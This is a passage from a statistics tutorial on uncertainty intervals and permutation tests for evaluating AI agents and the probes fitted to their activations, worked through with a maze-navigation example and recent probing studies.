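Bowyer and colleagues tested this approach on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies and generated 200 datasets of each size from each one. Even with 100 independent questions, a 95% interval based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When the questions came in clusters, the clustered Bayesian model was the only method they tried with the right coverage at every size. The ordinary bootstrap and the clustered standard error had too little coverage on small datasets.

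This is good evidence against using normal intervals on a small benchmark, but weaker evidence that one needs a Bayesian model. Bowyer and colleagues did not test a t interval on cluster means, a bias-reduced standard error or a wild bootstrap, each of which at least partly corrects the fault in the methods that failed. They also simulated the data from the model and priors that the Bayesian analysis assumed. Coverage stayed close to the target when they drew the true θ from a different distribution, but they kept the original distribution of d when they fixed θ at particular values, and they describe no test with a different distribution for d.

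For the maze researcher, d matters more. The published code uses an exponential prior on d with mean 1, which implies a typical correlation of about 0.6 between questions in a cluster. That is reasonable for the reading test DROP, where the correlation was about 0.5. In the maze example the correlation is 0.05, so d = 19, and the prior probability that d is 19 or higher is about six in a billion.

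If she used that prior unchanged, it would overwhelm her data. A d of around 15 fits the eight maze accuracies best, but the posterior for d would centre on about 4, and the credible interval for θ would be roughly 0.42 to 0.74. With an exponential prior of mean 20, the same data would give an interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.70, yet either prior could pass for a harmless default in a methods section.

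*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a 2025 comparison of bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian methods, also notes that prior knowledge of model performance can be hard to express as a distribution. But a hierarchical model can represent correlations between tasks and make the result for a task with few questions less noisy. Earlier experiments on similar mazes would be the best basis for a prior on d. Without them, she should report the interval under at least two defensible priors. If her conclusion changes with the prior, the data from the eight mazes don't settle the question.

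Evidence for these models also comes from real agent data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares simple intervals, an item-level bootstrap, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian regression on question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark. On the agent benchmark, the cluster bootstrap's estimates changed substantially with the amount of data, while the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to it. Stability is useful when data are scarce, but a strong prior makes estimates stable even when it is wrong. Simulations with a known answer therefore better test whether intervals cover the truth.

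### Choosing what to report

A claim about only the tested environments does not require many environments. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a bootstrap for computer-use agents that keeps the tested apps fixed and resamples the scenarios, configurations and repeated runs within each app.

For other claims, the following rule is a reasonable starting point. The boundaries between rows are a matter of judgement, and unequal clusters or rare events are reasons to choose the more cautious row.

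| Claim | Independent clusters | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| These environments only | Any number | Each environment's result, with intervals from resampling episodes within environments |
| New environments or training runs | 1 | The result, with no population interval |
| New environments or training runs | 2 to 4 | Every result separately, normally with no population interval |
| New environments or training runs | 5 to 9 | Every result, with a t interval. From 6 clusters, a sign-flip test as well. For regressions, CR2 or a wild bootstrap with Webb's weights |
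| New environments or training runs | 10 to 40 | A t interval, CR2, or a wild cluster bootstrap |
| New environments or training runs | More than 40 | A bootstrap over whole clusters is usually adequate |

A hierarchical Bayesian model is an option in any row with two or more clusters if the researcher can justify the prior on how much clusters differ. With two to four clusters, this prior will largely determine the width of the interval.

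Even with eight environments, a population interval is sometimes the wrong thing to report. If the researcher picked the mazes by hand, the interval has no defined population to describe. If the probe works in two mazes and fails in six, an average with a symmetric margin hides the most useful finding. In both cases she should list the eight accuracies, each with an interval from its own ten episodes. With the variance components assumed earlier, those margins would be about 0.15, so accuracies of 0.58 in one maze and 0.66 in another would not show that the mazes differ.

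The wording of a result should match the unit of analysis. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) resamples whole "LLM-participants", each an independently seeded run of the same model, and states that the resulting intervals reflect variation in stimuli, trial order and the model's sampling, and do not extend to other models or versions. For the maze log, a comparable statement would be that one trained agent's probe averaged 0.60 over eight generated mazes, ranging from 0.42 to 0.80, and that the 95% t interval for the mean over new mazes from the same generator is 0.49 to 0.71.

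## Testing a claim about future decisions with a shuffled mapping

The intervals so far describe how much the probe's 0.60 might change with other runs or other mazes. The researcher shuffles which activations are paired with which turns to test whether the saved activations are related to the particular turns that followed them.

Let s(e, t) be the state recorded at step t of episode e, just before the agent acts, and let a(e, t + k) be the decision it takes k steps later. The future-decision mapping is the full list of these pairs. In the maze log, k is 0 because each state is paired with the turn that immediately follows it. With k = 5, the claim would be that the activations carry information about a turn five junctions ahead. The last five states of each episode would have no matching turn, leaving 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs. Shifting the whole column of turns by five rows would wrongly pair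 those states with the next episode's opening turns.

Number the pairs from 1 to N, and let σ be a permutation of those numbers. If f is the probe, the accuracy after shuffling is

A(σ) = (1/N) × Σ [f(s_i) = a_σ(i)],

where the bracket is 1 if the prediction matches the decision and 0 otherwise. The real log is the case where σ leaves every pair alone. The shuffled-mapping null is the distribution of A(σ) over all the permutations that a stated rule allows. Here the rule is to shuffle turns only within a maze. The null hypothesis is that all these arrangements were equally probable, a condition called exchangeability, which dependence between the decisions of an episode can break.

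"Shuffled-mapping null" is a descriptive, nonstandard name for a permutation test. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) traces the idea of permutation tests to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1935. Agent researchers already use similar tests. *The Right Future for Action* (2026) fits probes that predict the next 32 steps of a robot's movement from video features. As a sanity check, it shuffles the pairing of features and actions, and reports that the probe's score collapses.

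### The algorithm

1. Choose the statistic, the lag k and the shuffling rule before seeing the results.
2. Compute the statistic on the real pairing.
3. Permute the decisions among the states under the rule, and leave everything else in the log unchanged.
4. Run the same code on the shuffled pairs and save the result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 m times, and let b be the number of shuffled results at least as large as the real one.
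6. Compute p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

The formula counts the real arrangement as one of the shuffles. If the null hypothesis is true, the real result and the m shuffled ones come from the same distribution, so the real one is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks. The probability that b or fewer shuffled results match or beat it is therefore (b + 1)/(m + 1).

Many programs compute b/m instead, which is too small. Phipson and Smyth show that a test at level α using b/m rejects a true null hypothesis with probability (⌊mα⌋ + 1)/(m + 1), where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. With 20 shuffles and a 5% level, this is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles it is only 5.1%, but b/m can still be zero. In their example, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of zero, and these remain significant after any correction for multiple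 testing. Someone who probes every layer of a network at every time step faces the same problem.

When shuffles can repeat, (b + 1)/(m + 1) is slightly too large, because some may reproduce the original arrangement. The difference matters only if there are few distinct arrangements. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact.

In the earlier example, where most shuffles score between 0.48 and 0.52, almost certainly none of 999 shuffles will reach 0.60, so the researcher reports p = 1/1,000, the smallest value 999 shuffles can give. For a p-value near 0.05, 999 shuffles leave a random error of about 0.007, and 9,999 reduce it to about 0.002.

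The average accuracy across shuffles may not be 0.50. If the agent turns left at 70% of junctions and the probe predicts left at 70%, their expected agreement by chance is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so an accuracy of 0.60 is barely better than chance. This average can be calculated without simulation, and *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) follows the rule of never sampling a null where an exact expectation is available. However, calculating a p-value also requires the spread of the shuffled results, which the expectation does not provide.

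Step 4 has to include every choice the analyst made using the scores. Suppose she fitted probes to 20 layers and reported the best one. If she shuffles only for that layer, she compares the best of 20 results with shuffled results from a single layer. With 20 independent layers and no real association, at least one layer would reach p < 0.05 in 64% of experiments. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower, but she still needs to score all 20 layers in each shuffle and keep the highest score.

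### A case small enough to count

If the probe labels four states left, left, right, right, and the agent then turns left, left, right, right, the accuracy is 1.00. The 24 permutations of these four turns produce only six distinct orders, because two turns are left and two are right. Each order comes from four permutations.

| Turns after shuffling | Matches with left, left, right, right | Accuracy | Permutations |
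|---|---|---|---|
| left, left, right, right (as observed) | 4 | 1.00 | 4 |
| left, right, left, right | 2 | 0.50 | 4 |
| left, right, right, left | 2 | 0.50 | 4 |
| right, left, left, right | 2 | 0.50 | 4 |
| right, left, right, left | 2 | 0.50 | 4 |
| right, right, left, left | 0 | 0.00 | 4 |

Of the 23 permutations other than the original, three also score 1.00 because they only swap the two lefts, the two rights, or both. So p = (3 + 1)/(23 + 1) = 0.17. Even a perfect probe can't produce a significant result from four decisions. With eight decisions, four of them left, a perfect score would give p = 1/70, or 0.014.

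### Refitting the probe or freezing it

The researcher can shuffle the pairing either after or before she fits the probe. If she keeps the fitted probe fixed and shuffles only the test pairs, she tests whether its predictions follow the particular decisions. This is quick because each shuffle only requires rescoring. If she instead shuffles the labels used for fitting and fits a new probe each time, she tests whether the fitting procedure alone could produce such a score.

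*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a proposed standard of evidence for claims about how models explain their own answers, uses the second version to test whether "the fitting pipeline alone, stripped of cue identity, produces the same effect". It also uses another null, a random direction in activation space with the same pattern of variation as real activations, to test whether any typical direction would have worked. Refitting is a fair comparison only if the shuffled data give the fit as much usable information as the real data. Here the fit relied on comparisons between answer options, and shuffling changed which options were compared. In 200 shuffles for each fold of the data, the shuffled comparisons always connected all the options, while the real ones sometimes left them in two or three separate groups, so the shuffled fits were not at a disadvantage.

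The two versions can give opposite results. Suppose the agent turns the same way throughout each episode, and the researcher mistakenly splits the log by junction instead of by episode. A flexible probe can then identify each episode, output the direction it learned for that episode, and score 1.00. Shuffling the test turns while keeping the probe frozen lowers the accuracy to about 0.50, so p is tiny. If she instead exchanges the directions of whole episodes before splitting the data, and refits the probe, it learns the new directions in the same way and again scores 1.00. This second perfect score reveals the leak, but only because the shuffled directions appear in both the fitting and test data. If she scored the refitted probes on the true test turns, their accuracy would average about 0.50 and she would miss the leak.

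Refitted scores on true test labels can also spread much more widely than frozen ones. A probe fitted to noise still picks out some direction in the activations. If the activations vary mainly along one or two directions, and these separate left from right, many such probes will score well above or below 0.50 by chance.

The researcher should use the frozen version to test the maze claim, because she claims that the predictions follow particular turns. The refitted version is a useful second test, especially when the probe has thousands of inputs and the log has only a few dozen episodes.

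### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced selectivity, a measure that researchers often confuse with a permutation test. Hewitt and Liang were concerned that a flexible probe might memorise its task instead of reading information that a language model had already computed. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it as the label for every occurrence of that word. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

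On real parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a small neural network 97.3%. On the control task they scored 71.2% and 92.8%, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5 points. The neural network could memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about the language model. A permutation test would not detect this difference, because shuffling labels across occurrences gives the same word different labels in different places. With no consistent label for each word to memorise, both probes would pass easily.

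*EVOKE* (2026) applies the idea to an agent that handles objects in simulated games. Its probes predict an action's consequences, such as whether an object ends up hot or clean, and its control task assigns a fixed random label to each combination of verb, object type and receptacle type. The equivalent for the maze log would be a fixed random turn for each junction of each maze, the same in all ten runs. This control works only if the test episodes come from mazes that also appear in the fitting data. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can do no better than chance on the control task for types it has never seen. If the researcher holds out whole mazes, the control accuracy will be about 0.50 however flexible her probe is, and selectivity will just be accuracy above chance.

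Some recent studies use "selectivity" for a comparison with shuffled labels. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained networks to follow a chain of links among 16 nodes, then subtracted the accuracy of a probe fitted to shuffled labels from that of a probe fitted to the real ones. The shuffled-label probe should score close to 1/16, so the difference mostly measures accuracy above chance and is little evidence about memorising. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports two controls. The first gives every state at the same position in a chain of reasoning one fixed random label, which tests what the probe detects beyond position. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which tests whether the probe can separate successes from failures at the same position. All 50 of the study's main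 probes beat the second control, by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUROC on average for its two models.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure because a control task can be trivial and quite unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same label in a control task, so the best possible model is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method, which probes a language model by prompting it, scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, but another test in the same study pointed to the opposite conclusion. The study questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone, since the representation may make some of the memorising easy. Selectivity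 is still useful for choosing between probes with similar accuracy, but it is not a significance test and does not provide a p-value.

### One shuffle is a reference point

A control task usually has one random labelling, and many studies shuffle only once or a few times. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) fits one shuffled-target control for each environment and physical variable, and expresses every probe's error as a percentage of that control's error. A control fitted to shuffled targets can learn little more than their average, so 100% means the probe does roughly no better than guessing the average. A single shuffle is enough to put variables with different units on a common scale. But a score of 95% could be a real effect or an ordinary result of shuffling, and one shuffle isn't enough to distinguish them, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/2.

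In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) probed a language model that decides whether to speak up or stay silent in a group conversation. One probe predicted which of five kinds of problem the conversation contained, such as a factual error. Guessing should give a balanced accuracy of 0.20, but probes fitted to shuffled labels scored about 0.29 on average over five random seeds, which Mendi and Bent sensibly treat as the effective floor. In *How large an effect would we have seen?*, Adeika and Osuagwu (2026) similarly warn that theoretical chance levels are misleading for small test sets when decoding speech from scalp recordings.

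Before the model reasoned, the real probe scored 0.506, far above the floor. After it reasoned, the score was 0.335, which is only 0.045 above the shuffled average, though well above 0.20. The test split had around 60 conversations, so a single score has a standard error of about 0.06, and many individual shuffles might reach 0.335. Five shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/6. Mendi and Bent used 2,000 shuffles in another analysis, which tested whether two probes agreed. The same number here would have shown how unusual 0.335 is.

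### A probe for links between tool calls

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, report a permutation null and several baselines, and the baselines matter more. Their agent, the open language model Qwen3-32B, answered customer service requests for a simulated shop by calling tools. A later call often needs the result of an earlier one. For example, one call looks up a customer's identification number, and the next uses that number to find an order. Sun and Kazakov recorded a link between two calls if at least four consecutive characters of the first call's output reappeared in the second call's arguments. Of the 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 episodes, 286 were linked.

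For each pair, a logistic regression probe used 10,240 numbers from the model's activations just after each of the two calls to predict whether the calls were linked. The agent had already written the second call by then, so the probe recovers a link between past decisions and does not forecast a future one. Sun and Kazakov left out one episode at a time, fitted the probe to the rest, and computed one AUROC from all the held-out predictions. The AUROC was 0.869, with a 95% interval of 0.801 to 0.930 from resampling whole episodes.

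They then shuffled the links among all 1,129 pairs and repeated the whole procedure, including the fitting, 500 times. They call this a Hewitt–Liang control, but it is a refitted permutation null because no type of call keeps a fixed label.

| What the prediction uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations, with shuffled links | mean 0.491, highest 0.565 |
| Activations of the same network with random weights | 0.755 |
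| Positions of the two calls in the episode | 0.792 |
| Positions and tool names | 0.823 |
| Positions, tool names and overlapping text | 0.830 |
| Activations of the trained network | 0.869 |

No shuffle came near 0.869, so the fitting procedure did not produce it from noise. Sun and Kazakov report p < 0.0001 because they used b/m, the share of shuffles that reached 0.869, which was zero. The p-value can't be that small with only 500 shuffles. It should be 1/501, or 0.002, which doesn't change the conclusion.

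But the shuffle is a weak test, because it destroys every regularity in the links at once. The random-weight baseline measures how much a probe can read from a network that has learned nothing, since even that network's activations reflect the input words and their positions. This untrained network also passed a permutation test with 200 shuffles, so passing doesn't show that training taught the model anything about links.

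The position baseline uses only five numbers, such as the order of the two calls and the distance between them, and no activations. It reaches an AUROC of 0.792 because the agent tends to follow the same sequence of finding the customer, finding the order and changing the order. Adding activations to these five numbers raised the AUROC by 0.078 (interval 0.032 to 0.127). Sun and Kazakov also report a gap of 0.131 due to training, by comparing the trained and random networks when both probes receive the position numbers. That gap overstates the effect of training, because adding the random network's activations lowered the score from 0.792 with position alone to 0.738.

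The last two baselines account for habits in tool choice and for text that the calls visibly share. The activations add 0.039 (0.012 to 0.063) over the stronger baseline. The probe is 0.378 above the average shuffle, but only about a tenth of that remains after accounting for what an observer could infer from the transcript.

The remaining advantage may depend on how one defines a link. Under a stricter rule, which counts only whole identification numbers passed from one call to another, the position baseline fell to 0.658 and the activations added 0.289. This supports the main finding. However, the check lists 414 links under the original rule, while the main analysis lists 286, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In a benchmark where the model plans all its calls at once, position alone scored 0.891 on indirect links, which run through intermediate calls, and the activations added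 nothing.

### What a small p-value supports

Rejecting the null hypothesis supports the claim that states and decisions are associated in ways the shuffle destroyed. For the tool calls, that association could come from call order or the agent's habits, which is why the baselines were necessary. In the maze log, shuffling within mazes rules out a preference for one direction in a particular maze as the explanation, but not a habit that changes during the episode, such as turning left early and right late. A report of the p-value should therefore name the shuffling rule and give the average shuffled score so that readers can judge the size of the association.

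Like any probe result, a small p-value does not show that the agent used the state. The state and the decision may both depend on something else, such as the view at the junction. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied language models that predict sequences generated by a hidden process, and found that earlier layers contained information about the prediction that later computation did not use.

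Sun and Kazakov's patching experiment also distinguishes information associated with a decision from information the agent uses to make it. They took 80 pairs of episodes that differed in a single link and replaced the activations at the earlier call with those from the other episode. At one late layer, this moved the probe's reading at the later call towards the other episode in 87.5% of pairs. The agent's next tool call did not move towards the other episode's in any pair.

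## Choosing what the shuffle must preserve

A permutation test is valid only if the arrangements it compares are exchangeable, and arrangements made by shuffling single decisions often are not. Suppose an agent repeats its previous turn 90% of the time. Whatever its activations contain, the agent is 6,561 times as likely to produce the sequence LLLRRR as LRLRLR, where L is a left turn and R is a right turn. Shuffling single turns treats the two sequences as equally likely.

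The usual remedy is to restrict the shuffle so that it breaks the link under test and keeps every other dependence.

### A probe that recognises only the maze

Suppose the log contains 1,000 decisions from each of two mazes. The agent turns left 90% of the time in the first and right 90% of the time in the second. A probe that decodes only the maze's identity predicts "left" throughout the first and "right" throughout the second, so its accuracy is 90%.

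If the researcher shuffles the turns across the whole log, half the turns in each maze are to the left on average, and the accuracy falls to about 0.50. Nearly all shuffles give between 0.48 and 0.52, so 999 of them produce p = 0.001. Only shuffling within each maze exposes the shortcut, because the accuracy then stays at exactly 0.90 in every shuffle and p = 1.

A second probe also scores 0.90 but detects some of the exceptions. In the first maze, it predicts "right" at 100 junctions and is correct at 50 of them. It does equally well with the left turns in the second maze. A global shuffle again gives about 0.50, so it cannot distinguish this probe from the first. Shuffling within mazes gives an average of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and nearly all shuffles fall between 0.81 and 0.83. The second probe's 0.90 is therefore strong evidence that its predictions contain information about particular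 turns, provided that turns within a maze are exchangeable.

### Six ways to shuffle

All six shuffles below break the pairing between states and decisions, but they differ in what else they break.

| Shuffle | What it keeps | What else it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Global: a turn can move anywhere in the log | The overall share of left turns | Differences between mazes and episodes, and all order in time |
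| Within environment | Each maze's share of left turns | Differences between episodes, and all order in time |
| Within episode | Each episode's share of left turns | The order of turns in the episode |
| Circular shift: all turns in an episode move along by the same number of steps, and those at the end wrap round to the start | Each episode's turns and nearly all of their order | The match between turns and step numbers |
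| Within time blocks: turns move only within short stretches of an episode | Each block's share of left turns, and so any slow drift | The order of turns inside a block |
| Whole sequences: episodes of the same environment swap their complete lists of turns | Every sequence, its step numbers and the maze's habits at each step | Nothing else |

The effect of each shuffle depends on what the probe has learned. Consider four versions of the eight-maze log:

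- The agent turns left 90% of the time in four mazes and right 90% of the time in the others, and the probe recognises only the maze.
- In every maze, the agent turns left at 90% of the first ten junctions and right at 90% of the last fifteen, and the probe recognises only the step number.
- The agent picks a direction at the start of each episode and keeps it, going left in five of a maze's ten episodes and right in the other five. The probe reads that direction.
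- The agent's turns have no pattern, and the probe reads each coming turn correctly 90% of the time.

| What the probe reads | Real accuracy | Global | Within maze | Within episode, or circular shift | Blocks of five junctions | Whole sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maze | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The step number | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The episode's direction | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
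| The coming turn | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The last five columns give the average accuracy after shuffling. If this equals the real accuracy, the shuffle has preserved the information the probe uses, so the test cannot reject the null hypothesis.

If the researcher claims that the activations carry something specific to the episode, such as a stored strategy, she should swap whole sequences between episodes. Under that shuffle, the first two probes fail because they rely on shortcuts, and the third passes. If she claims that the activations carry information about particular turns beyond any such strategy, she should shuffle turns within blocks inside each episode, a test that only the fourth probe can pass. The average in that row is 0.58 rather than 0.50 because shuffling a block of five leaves one turn in its original place on average.

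### Why persistence produces false links

A shuffle can give the right average accuracy but too narrow a range. Suppose again that the agent keeps one direction throughout each episode, and that the probe's prediction is also constant within an episode but independent of the agent's choice. The accuracy then depends on only 80 independent matches, so its standard deviation is about 0.5/√80 = 0.056. Shuffling single turns within mazes scatters them among the episodes, so the shuffled accuracies have a standard deviation of only about 0.010. A one-sided test at the 5% level would falsely detect a link in more than a third of such experiments. Swapping whole sequences avoids this because it keeps the long runs of identical turns.

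This error arises when both the turns and the probe's predictions persist or drift. If the predictions were exchangeable from one junction to the next and unrelated to the turns, shuffling single turns would still be valid, even if the turns persisted.

Neuroscientists have found the same problem when looking for links between brain activity and behaviour. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated an animal that learned from rewards which of two actions was better. They also simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task. They then used a standard regression to test whether each neuron's firing followed the estimated value of either action. With two tests at the 5% level, slightly under 10% of unrelated neurons should have passed for exactly one action, but 42% of the 20,000 drifting neurons did.

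They also simulated neurons that did encode the value of one action, and the regression detected 42% of them. Passing the test was therefore no evidence that a neuron encoded an action's value. When they removed the drift from the unrelated neurons, the pass rate returned to just below 10%. The regression treated trials as independent, but the estimated values and the firing rates both changed slowly, so it understated how much its results could vary by chance.

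Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten slowly drifting neurons over 200 trials and tried to predict an unrelated behavioural variable from them. The ordinary significance test gave a false positive in all 1,000 simulations. Other methods, including some based on cross-validation and circular shifts, had false-positive rates of up to 100%, so holding out some trials of a session does not solve the problem.

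Harris attributes these errors to the choice of observation. Two series x and y are unrelated if their complete histories are independent, that is, if

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y).

This allows each series to depend on its own past, however strongly. It also makes the session the repeatable unit, so a real link is one that holds across sessions. Accurate prediction within one session is not enough, because two unrelated series can easily drift together in a single session.

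### Learning agents that never met

An agent that learns by trial and error typically explores at random at first and gradually settles on a policy, so its actions drift by design. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) measured how this drift affects a permutation test. They trained agents for 12,000 rounds in two games, a public goods game in which each agent can contribute to a common pot or free-ride, and a congestion game in which the payoff depends on how many agents arrive together. They then paired agents from separate runs. These agents had never interacted, so any influence a test found between them was false.

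Their statistic was transfer entropy,

T(Y → X) = I(X_{t+1}; Y_t | X_t),

which measures how much agent Y's current action tells us about agent X's next action once we know X's current one. For each pair, they shuffled Y's actions 200 times and tested at the 5% level. There were 2,000 pairs in each condition, 20 from each of 100 independent sets of runs. Pairs in the same set share runs, so Papadopoulos and Psannis also checked their main conclusions using one rate per set.

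| Method | Public goods, one learner | Congestion, four learners | Public goods, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | 100% | 99.95% | – |
| Circular shift | 100% | 98.2% | – |
| Permutation within 32 blocks of training time | 5.25% | 5.50% | 9.80% |
| Ordinary permutation after dropping the first 8,000 rounds | 3.05% | 11.80% | 8.20% |
| Permutation within blocks, with transfer entropy also conditioned on the block | 5.05% | 8.55% | 20.25% |

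Each percentage is the share of unrelated pairs that the test flagged as linked. Ordinary permutation flagged nearly all of them because both agents act almost randomly early in training and almost predictably later. One agent's action therefore indicates how far training has progressed, which helps predict the other's next action. Ordinary permutation removes this relationship by spreading Y's early actions over the whole run. A circular shift keeps their order but still moves them to the wrong stage of training. For example, a shift of 6,000 rounds pairs one agent's exploratory half with the other's settled half.

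The two agents don't have to drift in the same way for this to happen. The rate stayed at 100% when agents started with different amounts of exploration or reduced it at different speeds, and also for artificial series in which one agent's probability of an action rose while the other's fell. It dropped to 5.80% when the artificial series had the same average probability but no drift.

Permuting within blocks works because the drift inside each block is small. With one or two blocks, the false-positive rate was still 100%. It fell to 78% with four blocks and 16.5% with eight, and stayed between 2% and 5.5% for all settings tried from 16 to 256 blocks. Each rate comes from only 200 pairs, so the small differences within that last range mean little. The number of blocks matters less than whether behaviour is roughly stable inside each one. When the action probabilities of artificial series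 changed appreciably within blocks, the rate rose to 31.75%.

None of the three remedies worked in the public goods game with four learners, and Papadopoulos and Psannis don't know why. The four agents kept changing after exploration had levelled off. Only 43.7% of their later action series passed a test for stable behaviour, compared with 95.7% when there was one learner. But the pass rate was also low in the congestion game, at 56.8%, and permuting within blocks did work there. A block shuffle that is valid in one game may therefore not be valid in another. The safest check is to run the same test on pairs that cannot be linked, such as states from one run and decisions from another, and count how often it rejects.

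### When the step number is enough

Many agents change in a regular way during an episode, so activations that only track elapsed steps can predict a great deal. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) studied how long a written plan continues to affect a language model's activations. The agent, Llama-3.1-70B, wrote a plan early in each of 80 household tasks in a text game. Mehta and Datta replayed every later step with and without the exchange containing the plan and measured how far the activations differed. The difference averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second.

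One probe used activations from an early layer to distinguish the second action after the plan from the fourth and later ones. Its AUROC was 1.000, while a probe with shuffled labels scored 0.297. (Mehta and Datta attribute a score so far below 0.5 to noise in a small sample.) The first probe could have relied on the step number alone, since a separate linear model predicted the step number from the same activations with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect. The comparison with shuffled labels could not rule this out, because shuffling also broke the link between the labels and the step number.

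Shuffling labels among activations at the same step would normally expose such a shortcut, but here it would change nothing because the step alone determines the label. Mehta and Datta's main analysis instead predicts the size of the difference, which can vary between tasks at the same step. It uses 1,360 states from the 80 tasks and tests the probe only on tasks excluded from its training. The probe reached an R² of 0.847, compared with 0.575 for a baseline that used only the step number and its square.

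This is much better evidence that the activations carry information beyond elapsed time. The baseline may be too weak, though, because the difference drops steeply and then changes more slowly, and a quadratic curve fits that shape poorly. A separate average for each step would be a fairer baseline. A permutation test could give each task another task's complete series of differences, which would preserve both the average at each step and the persistence within each task.

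Adeika and Osuagwu found an extreme version of the problem in a widely used collection of brain recordings, where time within each session completely determines the experimental condition. A classifier that separates the conditions in such data may be detecting slow drift in the recording rather than the condition itself. No shuffle can separate these two explanations, because a shuffle that preserves time leaves every condition label in place. Their checks for suspiciously good results include a decoder that receives only the trial number. The maze researcher can likewise use a baseline that receives only the maze and the step number.

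### Swapping whole decision sequences

Swapping complete sequences between episodes of the same maze preserves persistence, drift and step-number habits. The researcher keeps each episode's states in place and gives it the full list of turns from another episode in that maze, so that the state at step 7 is paired with the other episode's turn at step 7. Some shuffles will give an episode its own turns back, and she should allow this because the test is no longer exact if she forbids it.

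Harris tested the equivalent procedure for brain recordings, which pairs the neural activity from one session with the behaviour from another. The p-values were evenly spread when activity and behaviour were unrelated and concentrated near zero when they were related. Papadopoulos and Psannis tried a related method on learning agents. They estimated transfer entropy across 30 to 50 runs at each round and shuffled which run supplied the other agent's actions. This method flagged 1 of 30 unrelated pairs in the public goods game and 2 of 30 in the congestion game. Thirty tests are too few to establish an exact false-positive rate, but enough to show that it is below 100%.

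The number of possible arrangements can be a problem when episodes are few. In a single environment with E episodes there are E! arrangements, which limits the p-value:

| Episodes in one environment | Arrangements | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.0083 |

Harris recommends at least five sessions. Four can reach the 5% level only if the real pairing beats all 23 others. Identical sequences reduce the number of distinct pairings, so if three of four episodes contain exactly the same turns, only four pairings remain and p can't fall below 0.25.

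Each maze can be shuffled separately, so the numbers of possible arrangements multiply across mazes. Two episodes in each of eight mazes give 2⁸ = 256 arrangements, and ten episodes in each give too many to enumerate. The design with 80 mazes and one episode in each gave the smallest standard error for the average accuracy, but this test would be impossible because a single episode can't be shuffled within its maze. This is another reason to run at least two episodes per maze.

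Episodes of different lengths also need care. Suppose one maze has four episodes with 12, 20, 25 and 31 decisions, 88 in all. A sequence of 12 turns can't fill an episode of 31 states. The researcher has several options, each with a cost:

| Rule | Decisions used | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Cut all four episodes to 12 decisions | 48 | 24 |
| Drop the shortest episode and cut the others to 20 | 60 | 6 |
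| Swap only within two pairs of similar length, cut to 12 and 25 | 74 | 4 |

She must compute the real statistic on the same shortened episodes, because a difference between the full real log and shortened shuffled logs might come from the missing later steps. Shortening also narrows the claim to the early part of the episodes. If episodes end when the agent succeeds, their length depends on its decisions, and dropping the short ones would remove its quickest successes.

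Maze episodes of equal length must still be exchangeable. They are not exchangeable if the agent carries a memory from one episode to the next, or if the experimenter changed a setting halfway through. Harris gives the example of sessions recorded one after another while both the recording quality and the animal's performance decline. The two will be correlated across sessions even if neither affects the other. The maze researcher should check for trends across the episodes in the order she ran them. If the starting position varies, she can swap only between episodes with the same start, because otherwise the test may detect only where each episode began.

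When too few episodes are available, one alternative is Harris's linear shift method, which compares the middle section of one series with shifted sections of the other, without wrapping the end round to the start. In simulations with no real link between the series, its conservative version rejected the null hypothesis less than 3% of the time. But the method requires one series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over the episode. It also needs at least 19 shifts in each direction to reach the 5% level, so a 25-decision episode is too short.

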